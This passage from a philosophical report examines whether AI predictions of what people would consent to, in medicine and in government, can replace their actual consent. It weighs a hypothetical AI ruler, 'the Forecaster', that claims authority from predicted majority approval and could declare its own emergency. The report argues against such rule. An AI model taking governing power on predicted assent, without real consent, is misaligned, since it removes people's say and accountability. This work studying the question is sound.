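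*Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs his argument. If matching a patient's values is enough to respect her autonomy when she is unconscious, it should be enough when she is awake. But then a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a patient who was able to discuss it, on the reasonable assumption that she would approve. Since that would be wrong, matching her values can't be enough in either case.

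Earp and colleagues answer that respect for autonomy requires different things in different circumstances. When patients can decide, their current choices have clear priority, and deceiving them undermines those choices however well the treatment fits their values. When patients can't decide, doctors should look first for specific instructions the patients gave in advance, then for evidence of the patients' general values. Earp and colleagues add that Annoni's demand for explicit, specific consent would rule out many accepted practices, including advance directives, broad consent to medical research, repeat prescriptions and emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

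Most of these practices are weaker examples of acting without consent than they seem, because they extend an agreement the person did give to a situation it didn't mention. People with advance directives and people who let researchers store their tissue for future studies have signed something. A patient on a repeat prescription agreed to the drug when he first took it. Only the unconscious emergency patient, who can't be asked, may have agreed to nothing.

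Starke and Jox believe that respecting a patient takes more than a perfect prediction, since a decision could match the patient's wishes by pure chance. They think respect also depends on how people reach the decision, and on whether the one deciding is a person who understands the patient's reasons. They doubt that keeping a relative in charge would solve this, because a relative who knew the machine was more accurate would hardly dare to disagree with it.

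Earp and colleagues respond that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment, even if nobody understands why he would or wouldn't. This seems right for a family that has no better evidence, although relatives might still defer to the machine too readily. If a husband who has known his wife for thirty years can feel intimidated by the machine's record of accuracy, a parliament could too.

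### What a predictor should predict

The 2026 review also shows that the personalised predictor isn't meant to predict assent as this report uses the term. Suppose a patient has always refused injections because she is terrified of needles. An accurate forecast would be that she will refuse again. Earp and colleagues say they want to identify treatments that fit her deeper values, and those may include an injection she would have refused.

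That may be kinder to her, but it relies on hypothetical consent and makes the prediction harder to check. Predictions about patients who can't answer are already hard to check, because these patients may have left no record of their wishes and may die without recovering. Those who do recover may no longer want what they wanted before. Researchers therefore ask people who can still make decisions what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and compare their answers with the predictions. But the woman who fears needles would say no in that test too, so a model that correctly identified her deeper values would score lower.

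### When the patient can answer

Lamanna and Byrne ask whether a sufficiently accurate algorithm should replace human decision makers even when the patient is able to decide. They imagine a man with prostate cancer who learns that 90% of the patients most like him chose to wait and watch, and that the 10% who chose active treatment were more likely to regret their decision. They think this information would be useful to him, but that he shouldn't automatically defer to it.

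Past choices can reflect other people's influence. In a study of men with prostate cancer, the kind of specialist a man saw was the best predictor of his treatment. Those who saw urologists tended to choose surgery, and those who saw radiation oncologists tended to choose radiotherapy. An algorithm trained on their records could predict the next man's choice very well because it had learned how doctors steer patients. Lamanna and Byrne also worry about patients who understand less about medicine and tend to choose a worse treatment. If an algorithm automatically gave similar patients that treatment, the new records would make its predictions look even more accurate.

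Better data might fix these problems, but their final reason doesn't depend on errors. They think making a decision is itself "humanizing and autonomy affirming", so routinely handing decisions to an algorithm would take something away from the patient even if the algorithm were right. They don't argue for this at length, but it is close to Scanlon's view that being given a choice is a sign of a person's standing.

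The two sides largely agree about patients who can answer. Annoni thinks that satisfying a patient's preferences isn't a substitute for her choice, while Earp and colleagues think that it sometimes can be, but not while she can still choose. They disagree about what to call it when a doctor does what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

Prediction can still be useful when people can answer for themselves. Earp and colleagues discuss letting a predictor draft an advance directive, which the person could then correct or approve while still able to. If she signs it, she gives the assent that had only been predicted. Similarly, the Forecaster could work out which proposal people would be most likely to accept, and officials could put it to a vote.

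### A German rule about badly informed patients

German law gives some weight to a prediction of what a patient would have decided, even when the doctor could have asked him. Under section 630h(2) of the Civil Code, a doctor has to prove that she obtained the patient's consent and explained the treatment properly. If her explanation was inadequate, she can argue that the patient would have consented even after a proper one. Lawyers call this the defence of hypothetical consent.

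Suppose Karl agrees to a hip operation after a surgeon explains most of the risks but forgets to mention nerve damage. She operates competently, the nerve damage occurs, and Karl sues. She can say that he was in severe pain, had tried every other treatment, and would have gone ahead despite a small extra risk. The courts let Karl answer that the missing information would have put him in a real dilemma. He has to make this plausible from his own situation, but he doesn't have to prove that he would have refused. If he succeeds, the surgeon has to prove that Karl himself would still have agreed. Showing that most sensible patients would have agreed isn't enough.

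This would limit what an algorithm could do for her. A model might correctly predict, with 90% probability, that Karl would have said yes, but he could still have spent a week agonising over the decision. The rule gives him some protection because he lost the chance to think about the risk, even if he would probably have reached the same answer.

If the defence succeeds, the surgeon doesn't have to pay for harm from a risk she failed to explain, but it doesn't excuse a badly performed operation. It also presupposes that Karl agreed to something, because the provision covers inadequate explanations but not cases where the doctor never sought consent. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a patient who had agreed to an operation only if a particular surgeon performed it, but another surgeon operated. The court refused to consider whether the patient would have accepted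 the substitute, because allowing that argument would have defeated the purpose of requiring his consent.

English election law has a similar rule. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, officials' mistakes don't invalidate a parliamentary election if it substantially followed the law and the mistakes didn't affect the result. A judge may therefore ask what would have happened if a polling station had opened on time. But she asks this to decide whether a flawed election can stand, and the rule doesn't let her declare a winner where nobody voted. If officials sent out a misleading leaflet before a referendum on the Forecaster, a good forecast might save the result by showing that the leaflet hadn't changed it. But the Forecaster would use the forecast in place of a referendum.

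### Having the say and living by one's values

In his 2017 paper on hypothetical consent, Enoch offers an explanation of why prediction seems to matter so much in S's case and so little in Karl's. He thinks people use the word "autonomy" for two different values: sovereignty, which means having the say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation, which means living in accordance with one's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can't serve sovereignty, because a person who would have decided something hasn't decided it. But it can serve non-alienation, because what someone would agree to may be good evidence of her commitments, and her life can fit them whether or not she arranged it herself.

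Suppose Ruth, a lifelong vegetarian, forgets to choose a meal for a friend's wedding, and nobody can reach her before the caterer's deadline. The friend orders her the lentils. Ruth hasn't chosen anything, but he has treated her better than if he had ordered the beef, partly because she would have agreed to the lentils. Now suppose he also signs her name to a petition against factory farming that she would certainly have signed. That is wrong, even though his prediction is just as good and she cares about the cause just as much, because a signature is supposed to show that she decided to give it.

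Doctors seem to divide along similar lines. In a survey of German anaesthetists and internists, Benzinger and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*) found a wide range of attitudes to AI predictions. They suggest that doctors who understand autonomy as sovereignty will find the predictions pointless, since they don't help the patient to decide anything, while doctors who understand it as authenticity may welcome them. They add that the first group should find relatives' guesses equally pointless, which is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts those guesses but objects to AI predictions.

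S can't have sovereignty, so it makes sense to pursue the value that remains. The Forecaster's defenders could say that a government that fits people's values is better for them than one that doesn't, even if neither held a vote. Enoch's distinction supports this, but it doesn't establish the Forecaster's authority, because deciding who governs is a matter of people making the decision themselves.

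The 58% is also fairly weak evidence of non-alienation. People often vote for reasons that have little to do with their deepest commitments, such as irritation with the government or a neighbour's advice. A forecast about a country also covers millions of people who disagree, whereas a prediction about S concerns one woman's treatment. Even if every Yes vote reflected the voter's deepest commitments, the other 42% might live under a government alien to everything they cared about.

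### Advice to ministers

Julian Savulescu, one of the bioethicists behind the personalised patient predictor, has also considered how policymakers could use AI predictions about people. *AI preference prediction and policy making* (Lim and Savulescu, 2026) distinguishes using these predictions as information from building them into the procedure that makes the decision. It also distinguishes predictions about groups from predictions about individuals, and predictions of people's preferences from inferences about their values.

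Policymakers could use predictions to look for likely objections to a policy, to check their own beliefs about what people would accept, and to help justify a proposal. Suppose a transport minister plans to close a city's car parks at ten in the evening, and a model predicts that night-shift nurses will be furious. She only needs to treat the prediction as a hint, and can call a hospital to find out whether it is true. The call takes ten minutes and, if the model was right, lets her avoid a bad policy.

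Justification is the use closest to the Forecaster's. If the minister tells the nurses that they would support her policy if asked, she is using a prediction about them as an argument against them, and they can reasonably ask why she didn't consult them. But if she says that she expected their support because of the model's prediction, and invites them to say whether the prediction was right, she is treating her claim as a hypothesis, as Müller thinks democratic politicians should.

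Replacing a procedure is a significant step even when the information is the same, because it changes accountability. A minister who receives a forecast can follow or ignore it, and voters can dismiss her for either choice. If a law put any policy with a forecast of more than 50% into effect automatically, nobody would be answerable in the same way.

### Knowing better than the people

Some philosophers would reject the question of consent and ask only which arrangement works best. Richard Arneson, in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), argues that people have a right to political power only to the extent that giving it to them produces the best results. A vote is power over other people's lives as well as one's own. He thinks nobody has a basic right to insist on democracy if a different system would protect everyone's rights better.

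This is a serious view, and it explains some things that consent theories struggle with. Parents have authority over small children because children need looking after, not because the children agreed to it. If an AI could reliably prevent famines and wars that elected governments blunder into, refusing it power in order to keep our votes would let people die, many of whom had no vote. An instrumentalist could also use predicted assent as evidence that a government would work well, since one that people would accept is likely to face less resistance and achieve more.

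Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people probably know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. Inferring that it does is the expert/boss fallacy mentioned earlier in connection with Rost. If a stranger on a bus knows more about nutrition than I do, her advice may be excellent, but I don't have to obey her. Estlund also holds that authority must have a justification that people can accept from every "qualified" point of view, roughly every reasonable one, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even a group that looks wiser, such as university graduates, may share unnoticed biases that cancel out the benefit of their education.

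An AI could also have hidden faults of this kind, and they might be harder to guess because it isn't human. But Estlund's reply is less absolute than its slogan suggests. It depends partly on reasonable doubt about who knows best, which enough evidence could in principle remove. His condition might then be met, and he might disagree less with the instrumentalist. The Forecaster isn't yet close to providing that evidence, since its record is about votes, not good government. The 58% doesn't help either, because Estlund's condition is about whether any reasonable person could object, and a majority forecast doesn't show whether the other 42% would have reasonable objections.

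Estlund does allow one kind of authority that nobody has agreed to. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured, and he refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks the passenger has to obey anyway, because his refusal is wrong and a wrongful refusal doesn't release him. The attendant's authority comes from what the passenger *ought* to agree to, so even a perfect forecast of his answer would neither strengthen nor weaken it.

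### Countries that can answer and countries that cannot

An adult population is nearly always like a patient who is awake. Officials can ask people how they want to be governed, and a referendum costs little compared with what is at stake. Annoni agrees with Earp and colleagues that a person's own answer takes priority while she can give one, and this is therefore mostly what carries over from medicine. A forecast can help officials decide what to ask. It might also justify small, easily reversed steps, such as a town keeping its library open late for a month because a model predicts that residents would like it.

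A predicted refusal is a stronger reason not to act than predicted assent is to act. If a doctor is confident that a patient would say no, he has a strong reason to leave the patient alone even before asking, whereas confidence that the patient would say yes is usually a reason to ask. The same seems true of governments. If the Forecaster predicted that 58% would vote *against* its rule, it would have an excellent reason to withdraw the proposal without holding a vote.

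Sometimes nobody can ask the people affected by a decision. Suppose a storm has cut every road and telephone line in a valley, and an AI that runs the dam has twenty minutes to choose between flooding empty farmland and letting the water reach a town. It predicts that 95% of the valley's residents would choose the farmland. The AI has no one's consent, but its prediction is a good reason to flood the farmland, and waiting for a vote would be unreasonable. The farmers may still deserve compensation, as they would if a human engineer had made the same choice.

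German medical law describes the limits of this kind of case. Section 630d of the Civil Code lets doctors treat a patient without consent if the treatment can't wait, they can't obtain consent in time, and the treatment matches his presumed wishes. By the same test, the AI could open the gates while the telephones were down, but it couldn't redraw the valley's property lines, because that could wait. It would have to start asking people for their consent once the telephones worked again.

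Somebody also has to judge whether people can't answer. Doctors find this hard even when they have no stake in the outcome, and Lamanna and Byrne cite a study in which health professionals failed to recognise incapacity in 42% of cases. A ruler has a motive to make the opposite mistake and judge a population unable to answer when it could. If the Forecaster could declare the emergency that excused it from holding a vote, it would again be certifying its own claim.

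Real emergencies have rarely made voting impossible for long. The United States held a presidential election in 1944, in the middle of a world war. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, but Parliament had to pass an Act every year from 1940 to 1944 to extend its term by a year. In May 1945, with Germany defeated and Japan still fighting, Winston Churchill proposed keeping his coalition government until Japan was defeated too, and suggested a referendum on the extension. Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, refused, calling referendums a tool of Nazism and fascism, and a general election was held instead. Gallup had recently found that 83% of the public approved of Churchill as prime minister. A government that treated approval as assent could have felt safe carrying on without a vote, but Labour won the July election by a landslide.
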